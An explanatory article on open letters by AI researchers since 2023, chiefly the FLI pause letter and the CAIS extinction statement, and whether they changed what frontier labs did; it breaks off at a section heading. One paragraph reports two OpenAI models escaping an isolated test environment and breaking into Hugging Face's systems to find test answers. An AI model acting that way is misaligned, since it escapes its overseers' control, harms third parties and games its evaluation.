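# Open letters and mass statements by AI researchers, and whether they changed what AI companies did

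## What the letters asked for, and how to tell whether one worked

An open letter is addressed to a particular person or body but published for everyone to read, with its supporters' names underneath. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly used open letters since 2023. Tens of thousands of people asked companies to pause training their most capable models. A few hundred, some of them famous, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development. These companies are the frontier labs, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

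The letters drew a great deal of attention, but judging whether any of them changed what a lab did requires some knowledge of how a lab makes a model and who at the lab had the authority to change that.

### The statements

The best-known letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed two months later. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

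Two more recent texts come from inside the industry. Early in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. In July, staff from several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), addressed to the US government.

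| Date | Statement | Addressee | Demand | Who signed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | All AI labs; failing them, governments | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Professors, chief executives, members of the public | 31,810 |
| May 2023 | *Statement on AI Risk* | Nobody by name | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | AI scientists, heads of frontier labs, public figures | About 600 |
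| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Nobody by name | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support | Scientists, faith leaders, policymakers, artists, members of the public | 71,390 or 134,015 |
| Early 2026 | *We Will Not Be Divided* | Google and OpenAI | Resist military pressure to loosen limits on use | Employees of the two companies | Nearly 1,000 |
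| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,171, later 1,324 |

The signature counts in the last column may not be reliable. The superintelligence statement's own site shows 71,390 names, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of its letters shows 134,015, perhaps because the two pages date from different weeks. The list also gives September 2025 as the launch date, but Fortune (2025) covered the launch on 22 October, when the statement had a little over 1,000 names. An early copy of *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 names, and the software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 soon afterwards.

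The signatures also differ in how well they were verified and how much power the signers had. The March 2023 letter leaked before its planned release, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed. For the May 2023 statement, the organisers confirmed each signer by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Those 600 or so signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These three had the power to change what their companies did, so their signatures are more relevant here than a far larger number from people without that power.

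### The organisers

Two American nonprofits produced the three best-known statements. One, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was founded in 2014 and initially run by volunteers. Its *About us* page gives its mission as steering powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks, which covers biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI. FLI often publishes open letters, and its *Our content* page lists several on autonomous weapons and one on nuclear escalation. In January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed the forerunner of its AI statements, a letter calling for research on how to make AI beneficial and avoid its pitfalls.

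FLI is also rich for an advocacy group. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* puts its 2025 spending at $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, and it takes no money from big technology companies or from anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence. FLI and the labs therefore have no financial leverage over each other. FLI's staff wrote the March 2023 letter after consulting the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The other signatories first heard of the text when FLI asked them to sign it.

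The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened in San Francisco in 2022 under Dan Hendrycks and does much more technical work. CAIS's *About us* lists research, building up the field, and advocacy as its main activities. It also runs a computing cluster that supports about twenty research labs. Its advocacy includes advising industry leaders directly, which makes the effect of its letter harder to measure, since a company that took up an idea from CAIS might have got it in a meeting.

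The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Decoder's article *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

### How a frontier model comes about, and who decides

A frontier model starts with a training run, a long computation in which the model learns from data. Engineers measure a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered that total computation is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover every run above some threshold.

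After the main training run, developers refine the model. Much of this work is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment, says that improvements in capability increasingly come from this later refinement. A limit that counted only the main run would let a lab keep improving the model it already had.

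Staff are then supposed to test the model for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in its safeguards. The next step is deployment, which means putting the model to use for customers or inside the company. A lab may also give the model tools and a goal and let it take many steps with little human direction. A model used this way is called an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update chaired by Bengio, describes developers as spreading safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

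Real projects do not follow this order. A model can work as an agent inside a lab months before release, or without any planned release. Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* how two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026. They broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to the test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. A demand about releases would not have covered that model, even if OpenAI had fully complied.

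Labs partly explain who decides in their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) assigns the job of assessing safeguards to a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders, which can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, so a letter that persuaded the whole group would secure only a recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), major model releases.

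Under these rules, a model that reaches the "High" level of capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment. OpenAI explains that only models at the "Critical" level also need safeguards to contain the risk during development. People who ask for a halt to training are therefore usually asking for something that the company's own rules do not require. The same few executives presumably decide whether to start a large run, since it commits so much money and computing power.

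### Three routes to a company's decision

The most direct route is to persuade those executives. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried this in March 2023, when it addressed the labs first and governments only as a fallback. Outside signers have arguments and publicity, but little that the labs need and they could withhold. Competition also works against them, because a lab that stops alone gives up its lead to the others. FLI used this as an argument for the letter, suggesting that the labs would themselves like a pause and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. The argument is coherent, but it depends on every lab agreeing, because if four agree and a fifth does not, the four have much the same reason to continue.

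Governments can in principle bind everyone at once, which is why later letters rely on them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a problem in game theory in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. An authority that can check compliance and impose the same rules on every lab changes those incentives. Governments can also stop a product. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after US officials judged its capabilities. Nolan does not attribute either decision to a letter.

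The drawback of the government route is that a letter has to persuade officials, the officials have to make a rule, and the rule has to constrain a particular training run or release. Organisers tend to claim success at the first step. Within days of the pause letter, FLI reported that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had used it to urge member states to move faster on AI ethics. That report may well be accurate, but UNESCO has no power to halt a training run.

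A third way to influence a lab is through its own staff, who have leverage because the company needs their work, but who also have more to lose. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former employees asked for protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. The people who know most about a lab's plans may therefore be less free than outsiders to write about them.

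Staff and management can each influence the other. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape *Pacing the Frontier*. He had also discussed tools for pacing AI with the White House. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed the statement. In such a case, the employees may be asking for something management already supports. Management may also welcome a thousand staff signatures as support for something it already wanted from Washington.

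### Four questions to put to every letter

To decide whether a letter worked, one can ask:

1. Did the thing it asked for happen?
2. Did it happen after the letter appeared?
3. Did the company give the letter as a reason?
4. Would the company probably have done the same anyway?

How easily we can tell whether a letter changed what companies did depends on what it asked for. A six-month pause in a stated kind of training either happens or doesn't, but the May 2023 statement gave companies no instruction to carry out or refuse, so the question hardly applies to it. Its organisers wanted to create common knowledge, so that people who took the most severe risks seriously would know that others did too, and know that the others knew it. A statement can do that even if every lab carries on as before. *Pacing the Frontier* asks no company to slow down now, so a lab that kept training at full speed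 after it was published would not have defied it.

A company's own explanation is useful evidence but not decisive, because executives have a motive to credit a letter when they want to look responsive and to keep quiet about it when they don't want to encourage another. It is even harder to determine a letter's counterfactual effect, the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the letter. Nobody can observe that difference, so one can only estimate it from the company's earlier plans, what its rivals did, and other events at the time.

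A lab's public actions after a letter may not show whether the letter worked. Suppose five hundred researchers publish a letter on 1 March asking a lab to postpone its next model, and on 10 March the lab announces a two-month delay. The letter would appear to have caused the delay even if the lab had learned in February that its new chips would arrive late and it would miss the date anyway. Now suppose the lab instead launches on schedule and newspapers call the letter a failure. The letter could still have had an effect that nobody outside the lab hears about, for example if a product manager withdrew a proposal to give the model access to customers' email accounts because it would look bad so soon after the letter.

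Real cases are harder to judge than the invented one because several possible causes tend to arrive together. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in. Axios counts four other manifestos and proposals from the heads of AI and chip companies in the same two weeks of July 2026. OpenAI cited the incident when it explained why it had shut down the prototype involved.

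A lack of evidence also tells us more in some cases than in others. A company can abandon a product idea without outsiders learning of it for years, but the pause that FLI asked for in March 2023 was to be "public and verifiable", so people would have noticed it. If no such pause came to light, none took place, and only smaller or indirect effects remain in question.

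## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4.

### What FLI asked for

The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", with a government moratorium as the fallback. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, FLI defends this standard by citing the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. But those principles only rule out an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier standard to meet.

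FLI wanted most AI work to continue. Companies could keep doing research and selling systems already on the market, and very few firms were able to do the kind of training FLI wanted paused. It asked policymakers for more, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The letter quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast their computing power grew. The letter replied that this point had come. OpenAI could therefore hardly reject limits in principle, and the disagreement was about timing.

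FLI also argued that scientists had paused research before. Its main example was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the biologists had paused their own experiments, while very few of the 2023 signatories had a large training run they could pause.

### What "more powerful than GPT-4" meant

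Outsiders can estimate the total computation in a training run, the measure FLI proposed, in two main ways. If a company publishes a model's size, they multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). If the company keeps the size secret, they can estimate the total from the number and speed of its chips and how long it ran them.

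OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret, so in March 2023 only OpenAI knew exactly what limit every other lab was supposed to stay under. The research institute Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it labels low-precision. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI did not put a number on its suggested threshold. The labs could have quickly agreed on one if they had wanted a pause, but without a number nobody could have verified compliance.

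Computation is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. The start-up Inflection AI reported that it trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40% of GPT-4's computation and claimed that the model performed nearly as well as GPT-4. A limit on computation would give developers a strong reason to use it more efficiently.

Legislators nevertheless adopted the same kind of measure. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks" (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). That is about half the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

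### Two dates, several counts and some false names

Accounts differ on when the letter appeared. Its text is dated 22 March 2023, but press coverage began a week later. Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, and Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote on 30 March that it had come out "yesterday". Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) also gives 29 March as the date that Bengio, Mila's founder, signed. FLI had shown the letter to journalists under embargo, so 22 March is probably the date of the text and 29 March the date of publication. A six-month pause starting on either date would have lasted until late September.

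The signature counts are stranger, because they go up and then down:

- more than 1,100 on 29 March, according to Fortune
- more than 1,800 on 31 March, according to Reuters
- more than 26,000 later that spring, according to Entrepreneur's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Says There Is a Need For Governmental Regulation*
- more than 50,000 within two months, according to Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*
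- more than 30,000 in March 2024, according to Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*

FLI's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure counts everyone who filled in the form and the lower ones count only the names that passed checking. FLI stopped adding names to the public list on the day of publication but kept collecting them, so the two totals would have begun to diverge that day.

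Altman and Bill Gates both appeared near the top of an early list of signatories, though neither had signed. Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Anthony Aguirre of FLI confirmed both signatures were fake and said FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. After the embargo ended, Altman's name appeared again, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also names among the fake signatories China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter.

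Most of these pranks were harmless, but the fake Altman signature was not. A real one would have meant that the head of the leading lab was asking his own company to pause, and it would have mattered more than the thousands of other signatures combined. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust any of the list. The Future of Life Institute now checks every name by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each signature. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration.

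Many of the famous signatures were genuine, including those of Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed. Neither company appears on Epoch AI's list of developers that have trained a model close to GPT-4's scale, so a pause would not have interrupted a training run at either.

### What the labs did from March to September 2023

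OpenAI was the letter's obvious target, and an earlier version had stated that the company was already training GPT-5. Altman denied this on 13 April, speaking by video to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gizmodo quotes him as saying, "We are not, and won't for some time," and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. According to ForkLog's *Sam Altman disputes reports that GPT-5 is being trained*, he agreed with parts of the letter but thought it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

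Altman repeated the point twice within two months. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that he told the US Senate on 16 May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, and that in June he said GPT-5 was "nowhere close." Outsiders could not check these statements, and The Decoder notes that his April denial conflicted with a February analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley. OpenAI's later releases fit Altman's account better. GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025, and Epoch AI's list contains no OpenAI model clearly larger than GPT-4 before GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, is a borderline case because its estimated 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ by far less than the error in either estimate.

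OpenAI therefore did roughly what FLI asked without pausing anything, because it had no larger training run to stop. Altman also had a technical reason for not wanting one. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reports that he told the same audience that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways". He volunteered that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised "all sorts of safety issues" and that FLI had left out entirely. He did not say what they were (AIwire, 2023), but a pause in training would not have affected them, whether they were plugins, early agents or something else.

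Google is the lab most likely to have broken the pause. On a podcast on 31 March, the hosts asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. He replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" and said that no pause could work without governments, according to Fortune (2023). On 10 May Google announced that its next model, Gemini, was still in training. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.4 times its figure for GPT-4. That estimate is also rough, and the exact dates of the Ultra run are not public, but Google probably could not have released Gemini that December if it had kept to FLI's terms.

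Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023. FLI had asked for a halt to training, so the release would have been allowed, and the model was probably too small for its training to fall under the pause. Claude 2 is not on Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and the earliest Anthropic model on the list is Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. Before the release, Anthropic let an outside team, ARC Evals, test Claude 2 for dangerous capabilities, and the team concluded that the version it tested had none, according to *Coordinated Pausing*. That paper proposes a different kind of pause, in which all frontier developers stop certain work when such tests find dangerous capabilities. Under that rule, Claude 2's release would have been allowed because of its test results, regardless of the size of its training run.

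Musk signed the letter while he was setting up a new AI lab. He had registered xAI as a company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about three weeks before the letter became public, and he announced it in July. Critics suggested that he wanted to hold back competitors while he caught up. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, called that idea "hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter, although Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI. Musk did not break the pause, since xAI had no model large enough to be covered by it in 2023. But a six-month halt at the frontier would have helped him, so his signature is little evidence of whether he would have stopped a training run of his own.

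| Lab | March to September 2023 | Scale, against about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 | Would the pause have stopped a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No GPT-5 run, according to Altman; new products built on GPT-4 | No clearly larger run known | No |
| Google | Trained Gemini | 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Probably |
| Anthropic | Released Claude 2 | Not on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ | Probably not |
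| Meta | Released Llama 2 | About 8 × 10²³ | No |
| xAI | Started up | First listed model is Grok-2, from 2024 | No |

The Llama 2 figure comes from the same multiplication as before, using 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. It is about a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's estimated total, so Meta could have observed the pause and still trained Llama 2 as it did.

On this evidence, the pause would have stopped one known project at one company, and that company carried on with it. Most labs had no project to give up that summer, so the letter was a weaker test of whether they would give one up than the publicity suggested.

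### The years after the six months

Training at this scale soon became common. As of June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed over 30 publicly announced models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the first of which was GPT-4.

People sometimes wrongly cite that count as thirty breaches of the pause. FLI's minimum of six months had run out long before most of these models existed, and the threshold is lower than the computation used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI's full list names 33 models and gives a numerical estimate for 25 of them. By those estimates, only 14 took more computation than GPT-4, and one of those, GPT-4 Turbo, took only slightly more. Several of the eight without a figure, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, may well have taken more than GPT-4 too.

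The list does show that no lasting restraint followed. In February 2025 xAI, whose founder Elon Musk had signed the letter, released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. It used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

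### Did the letter give cautious companies cover?

If the letter changed anything inside the labs, it most plausibly made caution easier to defend. A chief executive who wants to delay a model has to explain the delay to investors and impatient staff, and a public warning from some of the best-known scientists in the field helps. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He thought the companies had slowed down, but conceded that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who also signed, did not believe that people with a chance of building artificial general intelligence would let researchers or ethicists get in the way.

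If companies had wanted an excuse to pause, at least one would probably have used the letter. Altman was not going to train GPT-5 anyway, so he could have presented this as a response to public concern and taken credit for it without changing his plans. Instead, he corrected the letter. There is also no record of another lab announcing a delay in those six months and citing the letter as a reason.

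Pichai's answer suggests why. Cover protects an executive from critics at home, but he was worried about rivals, and a letter doesn't stop them from gaining ground. Google was already under intense pressure. Struckman and Kupiec recount that its management had declared a "Code Red" after the success of ChatGPT and set up a fast-track review to release AI products sooner.

The letter seems likely to have had a smaller effect on what OpenAI disclosed. Between April and June 2023, its head, Sam Altman, said publicly three times what the company was not training, and in the Senate he spoke of the next six months, the same period FLI had chosen. Companies rarely disclose their training plans, and without the letter fewer people would have been asking Altman about his. His statements gave the public a little of the openness FLI had demanded, but none of the verification, and no training run changed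 as a result.

### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who agreed that AI was dangerous but thought FLI was worried about the wrong dangers. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that on misinformation, jobs and safety, FLI had described speculative future harms and overlooked the ones already happening. On misinformation, for instance, they were less concerned about mass-produced AI propaganda than about people relying on tools that get facts wrong.

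FLI had also cited scholars who criticised the letter. They included Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had written with a colleague *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI had also cited, objected that AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence, because people already use it in ways that could influence decisions about both.

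Tegmark replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserve attention, and that citing a paper means only that its authors support that particular sentence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed discrimination, misinformation, weaponisation and environmental damage among present harms it took seriously, and pointed to its earlier work on AI regulation. This fairly answers the charge of indifference but does not fully meet the objection, because FLI's main demand, a six-month pause, would have left every existing product on the market. Even if fully observed, it would have done nothing for people those products were already harming. FLI's proposals on liability and auditing might have helped them, but hardly anyone discussed those.

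Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a more practical complaint in early April, saying he did not think that asking one particular group to pause would solve the challenges. FLI had actually asked all key actors to pause, and wanted governments to act if the labs did not. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But Gates was right about what would happen in practice, because nobody was there to enforce the request and each company was left to decide alone. Pichai had already explained how a company would make that decision.

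In September 2023, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismissed the letter as virtue signalling, meaning a display of good character that achieves nothing. He had a stake in the issue, having also co-founded Inflection AI, which was then building large models. He had a point about the letter's effect on training, but his criticism is less convincing as an account of why people signed. Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed never expected a pause. They hoped to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, which is a practical aim, though not the one the letter stated.

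The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In an essay in *Time* on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He argued that making a superhuman AI safe could take decades, so six months would accomplish almost nothing. FLI had written "at least" six months and admitted that the governance measures it wanted would take longer. It hoped a short pause would help build the political will for them.

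Whether FLI or Yudkowsky was right depends on whether a modest demand is easier to win than a drastic one. It usually is, but even a six-month pause required every leading lab to trust the others, which they would not do. A longer halt would have needed the same trust and also enforcement by governments, which Yudkowsky openly said was necessary and FLI mentioned only as a fallback.

### FLI's verdict after a year

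On the letter's first anniversary, FLI's Aguirre wrote that the AI corporations "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up, with vast investments in infrastructure to train still larger systems. He welcomed a good deal of government activity from the same twelve months, including a US executive order, an international summit in Britain and the EU's AI Act, but did not say how much of it he attributed to the letter. He still thought the most powerful systems were "largely ungoverned".

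In March 2023, FLI believed that the labs themselves would like a pause. A year later, Aguirre wrote that the leading developers had shown "beyond all doubt" that they cared first about speed and their own competitive advantage. He concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside" and addressed his appeal to lawmakers.

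## The May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The pause letter was longer and contained a demand, a deadline and a list of policies.

### Why CAIS wrote only one sentence

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, wanted to unite experts who worried about powerful AI but disagreed about what would go wrong or what to do about it. A longer statement would have given each of them something to object to. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes him as saying CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because doing so "dilutes the message". Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had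 until then voiced such fears only in private.

CAIS got this agreement by leaving out almost everything a reader could act on. The sentence does not specify what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them or who should do it, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out. It also sets no date, and its comparison to pandemics and nuclear war offers little guidance. Governments manage nuclear weapons largely through treaties and inspections, and pandemics largely through research, stockpiles and disease monitoring. These approaches would mean very different things for an AI lab.

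### Who signed and who did not

CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The statement then reached the labs, where some employees also signed it. By the day of publication, more than 350 people had signed, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

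Few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter, but Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the May 2023 statement. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories also includes OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, its chief technology officer Mira Murati and its head of alignment Jan Leike, as well as several of Anthropic's co-founders.

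Meta was the large developer most clearly missing. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, was not on the list at publication. At least two Meta employees signed, but neither ran the company. The chief executives CAIS announced also did not include Sundar Pichai of Google or Satya Nadella of Microsoft, although Hassabis, who worked for Pichai, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, both signed. Pichai had already rejected a voluntary pause in March.

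### What an effect would look like

The statement did not commit its signatories to any specific action. A lab could have signed it and started the largest training run in history the same day without violating it, so nobody can show that a company complied with it or defied it.

Any effect of the statement would have to show up in other ways. A company might cite it when explaining a decision, or move money, staff or computing power from other work to safety, since calling something a priority means little otherwise. Companies whose leaders signed might also start to behave differently from those whose leaders did not.

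The statement may have influenced four later developments: a set of promises to the White House, OpenAI's pledge of computing power, a summit in Britain, and the labs' safety frameworks.

### The promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to:

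- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model
- help outsiders find and report flaws
- develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated
- report what their systems can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
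- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

According to the full text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien noticed a larger gap: the companies never said how the results of safety tests would affect their decisions to release a model. A company could in principle find a dangerous capability, report it and release the model anyway.

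OpenAI did not cite the CAIS statement as a reason for making the commitments. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said that policymakers were considering new laws and that the commitments would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to that discussion. The timing also suggests another cause, since President Biden and Vice President Harris had called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, before CAIS published its statement. Amazon and Meta joined the commitments in July, although CAIS had not announced any leader of either company as a signatory.

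The companies also had reason to expect regulation. When eight more joined in September, the administration called the commitments a bridge to government action and said it was developing an executive order (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Promising the government something early is a good way to influence what it later requires. The CAIS statement may have made officials more eager to get promises about severe risks, but they would probably have asked for something similar anyway.

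### How well the companies kept them

The White House set up no system to check on the companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

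The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores they report for individual companies. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with 92.2%, but that score is inflated because companies that made no such models got the points automatically.

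A zero meant that the researchers found too little public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Still, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government or that their testing covered every risk named in the commitments.

The study also allows a rough check on whether signing the CAIS statement went with better conduct. This table shows eight of the 16 companies:

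| Company | Score in the study by Wang and colleagues | Senior signatory of the CAIS statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| Google | 76.7% | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer |
| Amazon | 66.7% | None announced |
| Meta | 66.7% | None announced |
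| Inflection | 36.7% | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive |
| Stability AI | 36.7% | Emad Mostaque, chief executive |

The four highest-scoring companies and the two lowest-scoring all had a senior signatory. These six average 64.4%, slightly less than Amazon and Meta, which had none. Size and money seem to explain the scores better than signatures do.

We also can't tell from the study whether the commitments had much effect. The first seven companies averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway. The researchers recommend that companies publish what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell what changed.

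### OpenAI's promise of computing power

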